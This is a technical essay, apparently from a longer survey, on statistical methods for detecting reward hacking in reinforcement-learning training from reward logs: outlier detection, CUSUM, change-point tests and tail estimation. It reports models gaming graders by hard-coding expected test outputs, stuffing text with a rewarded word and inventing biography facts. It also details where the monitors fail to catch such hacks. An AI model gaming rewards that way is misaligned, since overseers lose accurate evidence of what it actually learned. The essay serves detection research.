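The developer has to work out in advance the highest score that honest work can earn, and save the raw score before the training software clips it to a permitted range. Pass/fail rewards seldom provide this kind of evidence, because honest work can earn the maximum. But if a task has no honest solution, for example because its tests contradict its instructions, any pass is suspicious.

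### Isolation Forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced Isolation Forest in 2008 as a way to find data points that are easy to separate from the rest. Shihab and colleagues first reduce each episode's rewards to ten features. These include the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), the kurtosis (how much of the spread comes from extreme values), the autocorrelation (how closely each reward resembles the one before it), the trend and the number of sudden jumps. The algorithm then builds many random trees:

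1. Draw a random sample of episodes, typically 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, pick a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values, and split the sample there.
3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until every episode is alone.
4. Average over all the trees the number of splits it took to isolate each episode.

Suppose there is only one feature, and 255 episodes have values between 0 and 1 while the other has a value of 5. The first cut-off has an 80% chance of falling between 1 and 5, which would isolate that episode immediately. A typical episode takes about ten splits to isolate. The algorithm converts an episode's average number of splits, d, into a score of 2^(−d/c), where c is the expected average for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 episodes. An average episode scores 0.5, and one that takes only 3 splits scores 0.82.

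Because the trees use several features, they can pick out an episode with an unusual combination of values, such as a fairly high mean with almost no variance. Separate limits on each feature could miss such an episode.

The user has to choose the score above which the detector flags an episode. Shihab and colleagues set this threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores in their training data, so the detector flags 10% of those episodes whether or not any of them are hacks. If the scores of later, honest episodes have the same distribution, a step of 768 episodes produces about 77 false alarms. If 20% of the training episodes are hacks, the detector can flag at most half of those hacks.

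Most of these features also need many rewards per episode. A game or a simulated robot can produce a reward at every step, but a language model often gets only one, at the end. A single number has no spread, skewness or autocorrelation. A developer could compute the features over a whole batch instead, but if the rewards are pass/fail, the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis all depend only on the success rate.

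### How a rare hack spreads

At a hack rate of 1 in 10,000, about 93% of steps with 768 episodes contain no hacks, and the first hack takes 13 steps to appear on average. If a developer reads every episode in one step and finds no hacks, the hack rate could still be as high as 3/768, or 0.4%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to read about 30,000 episodes, or 39 steps, without finding a hack.

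Training can start to amplify a hack after a single episode. If the hack is the only success among 16 attempts at a prompt, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when 8 of the 16 succeed. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in the Dr.GRPO variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes, they are 0.94 and 0.5, so the lone success has about twice the advantage instead of four times.

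For a group of 16, √15 is also the largest advantage GRPO can give. If the other fifteen rewards are zero, a reward of one billion gets the same advantage as a reward of 1. The advantages therefore can't show how extreme an outlier is, which is another reason to save the raw rewards.

Larger groups are more likely to include a rare hack. At a hack rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 16 episodes has a 0.16% chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 0.64% chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the episodes were hacks. It found that onset can come earlier with more episodes per prompt. Onset also depended on the initial hack rate, the order of the problems, the learning rate and chance.

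In one environment, a program could earn the reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that did this were simply wrong. Programs that clearly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a test of how rare a hack can be and still spread. The company trained a one-billion-parameter language model to write stories about an ancient forest, and added a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" rose from 0.31% to half in 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% by the time the run ended at step 100.

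Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to spread, but the evidence for the rarest words is thin. Its reported starting frequencies are all multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in one of 640 stories. The word's true frequency could therefore have been several times higher or much lower. Even a word that appears in 0.16% of stories is 16 times as common as one that appears in 1 in 10,000.

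Checking every group with exactly one success could catch rare hacks early, but it would also flag many legitimate successes. A policy that never hacks and has a 1% success rate produces a lone success in about 14% of groups of 16, or roughly 7 of the 48 groups in each step.

### Estimating hack rates by importance sampling

A reward log can't reveal a hack that hasn't happened yet. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate very small hack rates with importance sampling, which samples a rare event more often than it would normally occur and then adjusts the estimate to account for this. If a model starts its reasoning with a particular opening once in 100,000 episodes, and hacks 20% of the time after that opening, ordinary sampling would find one of these hacks about every 500,000 episodes. A researcher can instead start 50 episodes with the opening, observe about 10 hacks,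 and multiply that 20% rate by 1/100,000 to get the same estimate of 1 in 500,000.

In practice there are many possible openings. If the researcher draws each opening y from some other source with probability q(y), and the model itself would write it with probability p(y), then

estimated hack rate = average of H × p(y)/q(y)

where H is 1 if the attempt is a hack and 0 if not. The estimate is correct on average as long as the source can produce every opening that the model can.

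To get realistic openings, EleutherAI trained a copy of the model on hacked solutions to programming problems, without any reasoning. It then had the copy reason about the problems and used the first few words of that reasoning as openings for the original model. Each problem had a grader with a known flaw and a hint about how to exploit it. A second, secure grader showed whether a solution was a hack. For comparison, EleutherAI measured the real hack rate by sampling up to 64 answers per problem.

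The model learned to hack through supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) instead of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI gave technical problems with its reinforcement learning software as one reason. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes earlier experiments in which models learned to hack through reinforcement learning very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

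| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first three of these checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the estimate was about 60 to 100,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. EleutherAI describes the later estimates as converging with the measured rates, but some exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a hack rate.

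The early estimates failed because EleutherAI's openings described deliberate hacks, which were still much less likely than accidental ones. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 hacks had no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. In those cases, the model reasoned with no intent to cheat and happened to write code that exploited the grader. With so few successful attempts, a handful of very large values of p(y)/q(y) could determine the whole estimate.

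The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used it to predict which types of hack would later exceed a 10% rate, with an AUROC of 0.90 using the first few checkpoints and 1.00 using slightly more. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the negatives came from models trained on unrelated material. Telling those models apart from one trained to hack is much easier than predicting what a single reinforcement learning run will do. The method also requires knowing in advance which hacks to look for.

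### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

The tail of a distribution describes how often very large values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. In symbols,

e^(tx) · P(R > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. With an exponential distribution of mean 1, the probability of exceeding 20 is about 2 in a billion. With a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, the probability of exceeding 20 is 1 in 8,000.

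Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show why this matters for reward hacking. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Developers who train on a reward model's ratings often penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, in the hope that the ratings stay accurate nearby. The policy then maximises the average of U minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the new probabilities P differ from the original ones Q:

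KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof chooses a very high reward t and makes rewards above t occur in a share c/t of episodes. Since each of them is worth more than t, together they add about c or more to the average. The penalty is roughly

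(c/t) × log(c / (t × P(R > t)))

With c = 1 and the heavy-tailed distribution above, the KL divergence is about 0.08 at t = 100 and about 0.002 at t = 10,000, while the average reward rises by about 1.5 in both cases. For the exponential distribution, the same change has a KL divergence of 0.94 at t = 100 and 1.00 at t = 10,000, so relying on rarer and larger rewards doesn't reduce the divergence.

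If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero can't have a much higher average true reward than the starting policy. So when the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the true reward hardly improves. This result doesn't require the error and the true reward to be independent. It proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence will more likely grow during training as well, which could allow the true reward to improve.

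They prove a more hopeful result when the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The best policy's average true reward then increases without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can still fail when errors only average zero at every level of true reward. If the errors vary more for mediocre episodes, the highest proxy rewards come from mediocre episodes with large positive errors.

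To see the failure in training, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the ratings of a reward model. The error depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The policy wrote reasonable text at first, then filled its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this. Pass/fail rewards can't have heavy tails either, because they have a maximum, but a policy can still hack them.

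A heavy-tailed error could produce hacks that are rare but easy to detect when they occur. In the example with t = 10,000, the whole gain comes from 1 episode in 10,000, so most batches look normal. When the hack occurs, its reward is over 10,000, and any of the median or quartile rules will flag it.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the ratings of two open-source reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They had both models rate 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and had Starling rate 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's ratings were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's ratings of the chat model's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's ratings of the random text were heavy-tailed.

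Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for text with a high Starling reward. The highest reward they found was only 2.24, for text that the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Even light-tailed errors don't rule out hacking. Kwa and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which training on small reward models eventually lowered the true reward, and they suspect that the error and the true reward were not independent.

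### Estimating a tail from one batch

Whether a distribution is heavy-tailed depends on its rarest values, and a batch contains very few of those. One of the tools that Kwa and colleagues used is the Hill estimator, which takes the k largest rewards and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next largest reward below them:

Hill estimate = (1/k) × Σ log(rᵢ / r₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over the k largest rewards

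If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^α, the estimate should be close to 1/α, with a standard error of about 1/(α√k). In a step with 768 rewards, the top 1% is only 8 rewards, so k = 8. If α is really 3, the 95% range for the estimate then corresponds to α between about 1.8 and 10. A tail with α = 1.8 has infinite variance, while one with α = 10 would be hard to tell from a light tail in any realistic sample.

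Including more rewards in the Hill estimate reduces its standard error, but it also brings in ordinary rewards that don't help measure the tail. Kwa and colleagues had 30,000 Starling ratings of random text, as many rewards as 39 training steps would produce, and their estimate still fluctuated with the number of ratings they included.

The estimate also changes if a constant is added to every reward. If the largest reward is 8 and the comparison reward is 4, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.69. Adding 10 to every reward lowers this to 0.25, even though GRPO would train the policy in exactly the same way, because it subtracts the group's mean.

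Pooling rewards from many steps gives a larger sample, but it can mislead here, as it can with the dip test. If rewards are normal at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in half the steps and 0.3 in the rest, the pooled rewards have a kurtosis of 4.9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and can look heavy-tailed. A developer can avoid this by sampling tens of thousands of episodes from a single saved copy of the policy. Even then, 30,000 episodes have only a 3% chance of including a reward that occurs once in a million episodes.

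## Shifts in the reward distribution across training

Pooling rewards from many steps is misleading when the distribution changes between them, but a developer can also study that change directly. If a policy starts hacking at step 400, the rewards after step 400 come from a different distribution. Statisticians call the point where a distribution changes a change-point, and they have many methods for finding one in a stream of measurements. Most of these methods assume a process that should stay constant, such as a machine filling bottles, whereas a policy is supposed to change during training.

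### Runs in one direction

The simplest method counts how many steps in a row the mean reward has moved in the same direction. rlwatch uses this method to detect slow hacking. After a 50-step warm-up, it issues a warning when the mean has risen (or fallen) 50 times in a row and has moved by more than 0.1 in total. A single move in the other direction resets the count. The rule never issues a critical alert because, according to the documentation, it can't distinguish hacking from learning. The documentation recommends that developers read the model's outputs, and turn the rule off if they designed the reward to keep rising.

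The rule requires 50 rises in a row, so it will almost never trigger on raw batch means. With 768 independent pass/fail rewards per step and a success rate near 0.3, each mean has a standard error of 0.017, and the difference between two successive means has a standard deviation of about 0.023. For a 50% chance of 50 rises in a row, each rise needs a probability of 98.6%, which means the true success rate has to climb by about 0.05 per step. At that pace it would go from 0 to 1 in 20 steps and could not keep rising for 50.

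A developer could apply the rule to a moving average instead. Averaging over 20 steps lowers the required climb to about 0.0026 per step, or 0.13 over 50 steps, which healthy learning and hacking can both easily produce.

Quality control uses much shorter runs. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, describes a rule that signals when seven values in a row are on the same side of the expected mean. If nothing changes, such a run still occurs by chance about every 127 measurements, or eight times in 1,000 steps. The chapter warns that rules like this make false alarms much more frequent, and recommends adding up the deviations instead.

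### CUSUM

Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates the sum after every step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the mean reward at step t, μ₀ is the mean reward in the baseline period, and k is an allowance for small deviations. The sum Sₜ increases when xₜ is above μ₀ + k and decreases when xₜ is below it, but never drops below zero. The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls in the mean reward.

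The chapter recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. It compares a CUSUM, with k set to half a standard deviation and h to 5 standard deviations, to a simpler rule that flags any single value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.

| Shift in the mean | Average steps to an alarm, single-value rule | Average steps to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
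| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for small, lasting shifts and has fewer false alarms, though it is slightly slower for large shifts. Suppose the mean reward of a step has a standard error of 0.01. The chapter's settings then give an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 0.05. If a hack suddenly raises the mean by 0.02, each step adds about 0.015 to the sum, so the alarm goes off on the fourth step.

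Now suppose there is no hacking, and healthy learning raises the mean reward by 0.001 per step. Without any noise, the sum develops like this:

| Step | Rise in the mean since the baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 14 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| 15 | 0.015 | 0.055 |

The alarm goes off at step 15, when the mean has risen by only 0.015, though noise might move it a few steps earlier or later. CUSUM is working as intended here. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) explains that its main use is to detect a gradual shift or trend, and a healthy learning curve is a trend.

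A larger allowance only delays the alarm. With an allowance of 0.05, ten times larger, CUSUM raises the alarm at step 60, and it will never detect a hack that adds less than 0.05 to the baseline mean. If the developer instead resets the baseline to the current mean after each alarm, CUSUM raises a new alarm every 15 steps, for a total of 33 while the mean climbs from 0.3 to 0.8.

The baseline could also move with training. rlwatch's *Detectors* describes this option for two of the library's other detectors, and warns that a rolling baseline catches sharp spikes but adapts to slow drift without flagging it. If the baseline is the average of the previous 20 steps, a policy that improves by 0.001 per step is always about 0.0105 above it. With an allowance well above 0.0105, CUSUM doesn't raise an alarm during this improvement, even if all of it comes from a hack that spreads at the same pace.

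The chapter also describes an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent steps more weight:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2 and limits that produce false alarms as rarely as the CUSUM above, it detects a shift of one standard deviation as fast as the CUSUM does. In the example of healthy learning, it raises its alarm at step 14.

### Comparing two windows of rewards

These charts follow only the mean. A two-sample test can compare the whole distribution of rewards in an older window with that in a recent one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest vertical distance between the two empirical distribution functions:

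D = max over x of |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

Suppose all the older rewards are between 0.4 and 0.6, half of the recent ones are near 0.3 and half are near 0.7, and both windows have a mean of 0.5. CUSUM would not detect the change. But half of the recent rewards and none of the older ones are below 0.4, so D is 0.5. D loses this advantage with pass/fail rewards, where it is just the difference between the two success rates.

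For two windows of n independent rewards each, the 5% threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is about 1.36 × √(2/n), or 0.07 for two steps of 768 rewards. If correlation within groups leaves each step with only as much information as 140 independent rewards, the threshold should be about 0.16, and a developer who uses 0.07 will get many false alarms.

KSWIN applies the KS test repeatedly to a sliding window. In scikit-multiflow, an open-source library for streaming data, the window holds 100 values by default and the recent part holds 30. The default significance level is 0.5%. The library's documentation page, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN*, warns that this setting is very sensitive and should be below 1%.

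*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) runs KSWIN during the training of two cooperating agents. The speaker sees the colour of a target landmark and sends a message to the listener, which sees several landmarks and has to move to the target. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the listener's distance from the target. Training lasts 40,000 episodes, and the task changes after 20,000. In one scenario, the landmarks get new colours. In the other, the reward function changes so that the target becomes the landmark farthest from the original target.

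Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), does three things after each episode:

1. It averages the total rewards of the last 8 episodes to get a smoothed reward, R̄ₑ.
2. It updates a measure of variability, Vₑ = β(R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vₑ₋₁, with β = 2/3.
3. It applies KSWIN to the last 25 values of V, comparing the latest 10 with a sample of the earlier ones, and flags a change if D exceeds √(−ln α / m), where α = 0.0002 and m = 10.

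This threshold works out to 0.92. Exceeding it requires all ten recent values to lie on one side of some level and more than 92% of the earlier sample to lie on the other.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared PPR with two simpler detectors, one applying KSWIN to the smoothed rewards and the other to the raw rewards. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Change | Detector | Episodes until first alarm after the change | Alarms before the change | Extra alarms afterwards |
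|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Reward function | Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Reward function | Raw rewards | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Landmark colours | PPR | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Landmark colours | Smoothed rewards | 52 | 300 | 296 |
| Landmark colours | Raw rewards | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

The detector that used smoothed rewards had the shortest delays, 104 and 52 episodes, but these are no evidence that it responded to the change. It had already raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes, and random alarms at that rate would also have an average delay of about 67 episodes. PPR raised an alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes before the change, so its delays of about 250 episodes are much shorter than expected by chance.

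Smoothing probably caused most of those false alarms. Two neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, so ten consecutive averages contain far less information than the ten independent values the KS threshold is designed for. If the values are independent, ten recent ones will all fall above or all fall below ten earlier ones by chance only once in about 92,000 comparisons. This is consistent with the raw rewards triggering almost no alarms.

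PPR also depends heavily on its settings. In the colour scenario, averaging over 5 episodes instead of 8 raised the delay to 674 episodes, and averaging over 10 raised it to 1,100. Lowering β to 0.5 cut the delay to 142 episodes, but there were 44 alarms before the change instead of 8. With β = 1, PPR detected nothing in any of the three runs. The researchers chose their final settings to balance speed against false alarms, so PPR could do worse on a task it has not been tuned for.

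Saberi Khomami and Vassileva regard noise as the main limitation of monitoring rewards, because it can make a detector unstable and delay detection. PPR took an average of 251 episodes to detect the change in the reward function, with a standard deviation of 196. The colour change hardly showed in the average reward.

PPR squares the changes in the smoothed reward, so it responds to abrupt movements and very little to gradual ones, including steady learning. That would help during ordinary training, but PPR would also miss a hack that spreads gradually, and it doesn't show whether the reward rose or fell. The experiments didn't involve any hacking, and every correct alarm was a response to a deliberate change by the researchers.

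### A test for falling rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) develops a more powerful test for a different problem: detecting as soon as possible when a trained system, such as a self-driving car, begins to perform worse because its surroundings have changed. The system receives a reward at every time step of an episode. These rewards depend on one another, and some vary more than others. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner, the rewards stayed correlated over hundreds of time steps.

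The test treats whole episodes as independent of one another. From a set of recorded episodes it estimates the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of the reward at each time step and the covariance between every two time steps. If X is the list of rewards in a new episode and **1** is a list of ones, the test statistic is

s = **1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

The statistic s is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each time step's weight is the sum of its column in the inverse of the covariance matrix, so noisy time steps count for less, and time steps that nearly repeat each other share their weight instead of counting twice. The test reports a deterioration when s falls below a threshold. Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every time step, no test with the same false alarm rate is more likely to detect the fall.

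Suppose an episode has only two time steps, with uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, and both rewards fall by 1. Their plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall amounts to 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted test multiplies the rewards by 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so the same fall is now a full standard deviation. In general, the squared gain is

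G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**) / T²

where T is the number of time steps. In this example G² is 25.5, which means that a test on the plain mean needs about 25 times as many episodes to detect the same fall. G² is never less than 1, even if the rewards aren't normally distributed, though without normality the result applies only to long records. The test gains nothing if all time steps are uncorrelated and equally noisy.

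Many changes affect only part of an episode. To detect these, Greenberg and Mannor use a variant that multiplies the rewards' deviations from their usual values by the inverse covariance matrix and sums only the lowest results (the lowest 90% in their experiments).

To set the threshold they use a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial data by drawing repeatedly from real data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from recordings of the system working normally, and join them into an artificial record.
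2. Run every test on this record that the monitor would run in use, and keep the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed).
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose the threshold at which 5% of the artificial records would raise an alarm.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. The procedure also accounts for overlapping tests, such as when the monitor checks both the last 5 episodes and the last 50.

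Greenberg and Mannor trained agents on HalfCheetah, on balancing a pendulum and on making a simulated humanoid walk. They recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 normal episodes for each task, then changed the environment without retraining the agents. For example, they changed gravity, the length of the pendulum or the reward's penalty for using force. For each change, they ran every test on 100 separate blocks of 30 or 50 episodes. When nothing had changed, the false alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per block.

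When the cost of using force was raised, the new tests detected the change in all 100 blocks, usually within a few episodes. CUSUM, Hotelling's test (a standard test for a change in several means at once) and a test on the plain mean had very poor detection rates. On the pendulum task, the test on the plain mean did not detect a tripling of the cost. In HalfCheetah, the later time steps are the noisiest, and in some scenarios the standard tests did better with the first 100 time steps of one episode than with ten full episodes of 1,000 time steps each.

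The weighting can also hurt detection. On the pendulum task, rewards at some time steps have 100,000 times the variance of rewards at others, so a few low-variance steps dominate the weighted sum. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum, rewards rose slightly at those low-variance steps while others fell, and the new tests did badly. Running the variant for partial changes in parallel with the plain mean and Hotelling's test solved this, with only a small loss of power in the other scenarios.

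The test depends on a fixed policy. The slides for *Detecting Rewards Deterioration* list the order of work as training the policy, fixing it, testing it and running it in production. During training, every update makes the recorded rewards, and the covariance matrix estimated from them, a little more out of date. The test also looks for falling rewards, whereas a successful hack raises them. Greenberg and Mannor note that a developer could easily modify the method to look for any change. But a version that detected rises would also detect ordinary learning, and its greater statistical power would only make it do so sooner.

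The weighting can still be useful during training if a developer has several streams of rewards to combine. A language model often gets one reward per episode, so there is no covariance within an episode to use, but a large run has a separate mean reward for each environment. If two environments' means are uncorrelated and have standard errors of 0.02 and 0.10, the method gives the first 25 times the weight of the second. The bootstrap can also be adapted to draw whole groups of attempts at the same prompt instead of single episodes, which preserves the correlation within each group. For both the weighting and the bootstrap, the developer should take the reference data from a single saved copy of the policy.

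### Testing at every step

A detector that runs at every step has many chances to be wrong. If each of k independent tests has a false alarm rate of α, Greenberg and Mannor give the probability of at least one false alarm as

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If a test with a 1% false alarm rate is run at each of 500 steps, the developer should expect five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99.3% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, as in the dip test example. When successive tests use overlapping windows, their false alarms tend to occur together, so the correction is stricter than necessary and makes real changes harder to detect.

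Statisticians often measure false alarms by time instead. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) defines the average run length as the expected time until an alarm when nothing has changed, and describes the tradeoff between a long average run length and a short detection delay. The CUSUM in the table above has an average run length of 465 steps, which gives it about a two-thirds chance of a false alarm within 500 steps. Lowering its threshold from 5 standard deviations to 4 would cut the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 steps to 8.4, but false alarms would come every 168 steps on average. If a developer keeps the threshold at 5 and runs a separate CUSUM on each of 30 environments, one of them will raise a false alarm about every 15 steps.

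The usual calculations of CUSUM's run lengths assume that measurements are independent, but rewards seldom are. *E-detectors* (2022) provides versions of CUSUM that guarantee a minimum average run length without this assumption and work for any bounded reward. They keep a score that grows by at most 1 per step on average as long as nothing has changed. If the alarm goes off only when the score reaches 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000 steps.

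rlwatch limits the number of messages instead. By default, a detector that has issued a warning can't issue another for 100 steps, and a run can produce at most 50 alerts in total. This spares developers a flood of repeated alerts, but a false alarm at step 300 could suppress a correct warning at step 330.

None of these corrections does much to prevent alarms caused by learning, because their guarantees apply only while the reward distribution stays the same. In the earlier example, doubling the CUSUM threshold to 0.10 would lengthen the average time between chance alarms from 465 steps to about 70,000, but it would delay the alarm caused by healthy learning only from step 15 to step 19.

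### Shifts that come from the developer

Changing the training setup can also shift the mean reward, even if the policy stays the same.

| Change | Example | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data mix | Easy prompts (80% success) grow from 50% to 70% of the batch, and the rest are hard (20% success) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Curriculum | Prompts with a 30% success rate replace prompts with a 90% success rate | 0.90 | 0.30 |
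| Changed grader | The grader starts to accept a correct but unusual format, used in 10% of answers | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Changed length limit | 15% of episodes used to run out of space and score 0, and 60% of them now succeed | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Reward normalisation | The software starts dividing rewards by their standard deviation, 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

All five changes are large enough to trigger a detector, and the reward-function scenario in Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's experiments was a changed grader. Developers usually know when they make such a change, so they can mark it in the log and start a new baseline period afterwards. Saving the raw rewards avoids shifts caused by normalisation. But a new baseline also hides any hack that starts at the same time, which is a real risk when the change introduces a new environment with a flawed grader.

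A grader change can reveal a hack. If a developer fixes a loophole in the grader and the success rate immediately falls from 0.8 to 0.5, up to 30% of the episodes may have been using the loophole. The new grader might also be rejecting correct work, so someone still has to read a few of the episodes that used to pass.

### Narrower comparisons

Testing each environment separately prevents a change in the mix of environments from looking like a change in the policy. It also makes a hack confined to one environment much easier to detect. In the earlier example, one environment supplied 4 of the 48 prompts in a step, and its success rate rose from 0.2 to 1.0. With 16 episodes per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same prompt, this rise is about 7 standard errors of the environment's own mean, but it moves the batch mean by less than 2 standard errors. However, testing separately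 requires more tests, and the mix of easy and hard prompts within an environment can still change.

Another remedy is to compare two saved checkpoints of the policy on the same prompts, with the same grader and length limit. This removes every cause in the table above. Because neither checkpoint changes during the comparison, the bootstrap on whole groups is valid.

Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose half of 200 prompts have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% success rate, and each checkpoint attempts each prompt 16 times. If each checkpoint were tested on a separate random set of such prompts, the difference between their success rates would have a standard error of about 0.04. If both are tested on the same prompts and the developer averages the differences on each prompt, the standard error is about 0.0075, provided all the prompts improve by roughly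 the same amount. Running both checkpoints takes 6,400 episodes, about as many as eight training steps.

A developer can compare rewards across checkpoints to find the prompts on which the policy has improved, then compare the answers to those prompts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that comparing early checkpoints with late ones is necessary to see the shortcut, because a single response may look fluent. Its detector, an AI agent that inspects training logs, looks at several checkpoints and then narrows down when the hacking began. If a change persists once it occurs, a binary search can locate it among 1,000 steps in ten comparisons.

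The remaining option is to test for departures from an expected learning curve. The developer fits a curve to earlier training and applies CUSUM to the difference between the observed mean and the curve's prediction. A common shape is

m(t) = m_∞ − (m_∞ − m₀) × e^(−t/τ)

where m₀ is the starting reward, m_∞ is the level at which learning stops, and τ determines the pace. With m₀ = 0.3, m_∞ = 0.8 and τ = 200 steps, the curve predicts a mean reward of 0.50 at step 100 and 0.69 at step 300. An observed mean of 0.80 at step 300 would be 0.11 too high, and CUSUM would have noticed a gap of that size within a few steps.

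But the prediction has to be very accurate. If the developer takes the curve from a previous run and uses τ = 250 when the current run learns at τ = 200, CUSUM with the earlier settings raises a false alarm at step 26, even without noise. Widening the allowance to tolerate such errors makes small hacks harder to detect. A legitimate sudden jump in reward, like the one Sun and colleagues observed, also departs from any smooth curve. And if a hack was already spreading when the developer fitted the curve, the predicted rewards include its effect.

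## Why a rising reward does not reveal its cause

Honest learning can set off nearly every detector described so far. A better statistic might seem to be the answer, but a short argument shows that for some runs no statistic can help:

1. A reward-only detector sees the proxy rewards and nothing else.
2. Some honest run and some hacking run produce the same reward process, meaning that any sequence of rewards is as probable in one as in the other.
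3. The detector is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm on both.

On this pair of runs, the detector's recall equals its false positive rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. If it flags the hacking run 90% of the time, it also flags the honest run 90% of the time. However long the log is, this applies to CUSUM, the dip test and a neural network trained on thousands of old logs, because they all calculate their alarms from the rewards alone.

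The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first is true by definition, but the second depends on how much reward information developers choose to log. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to write short biographies. The reward combined scores for detail (the number of facts), correctness (the share of them that were true) and writing quality, with detail counted double. The average reward on test prompts rose from 1.26 to 2.42, but the model had learned to invent facts, which raised its detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered its correctness score from 0.23 to 0.11. The separate scores could have revealed this to a detector, but only because one of them measured something close to what the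 researchers wanted.

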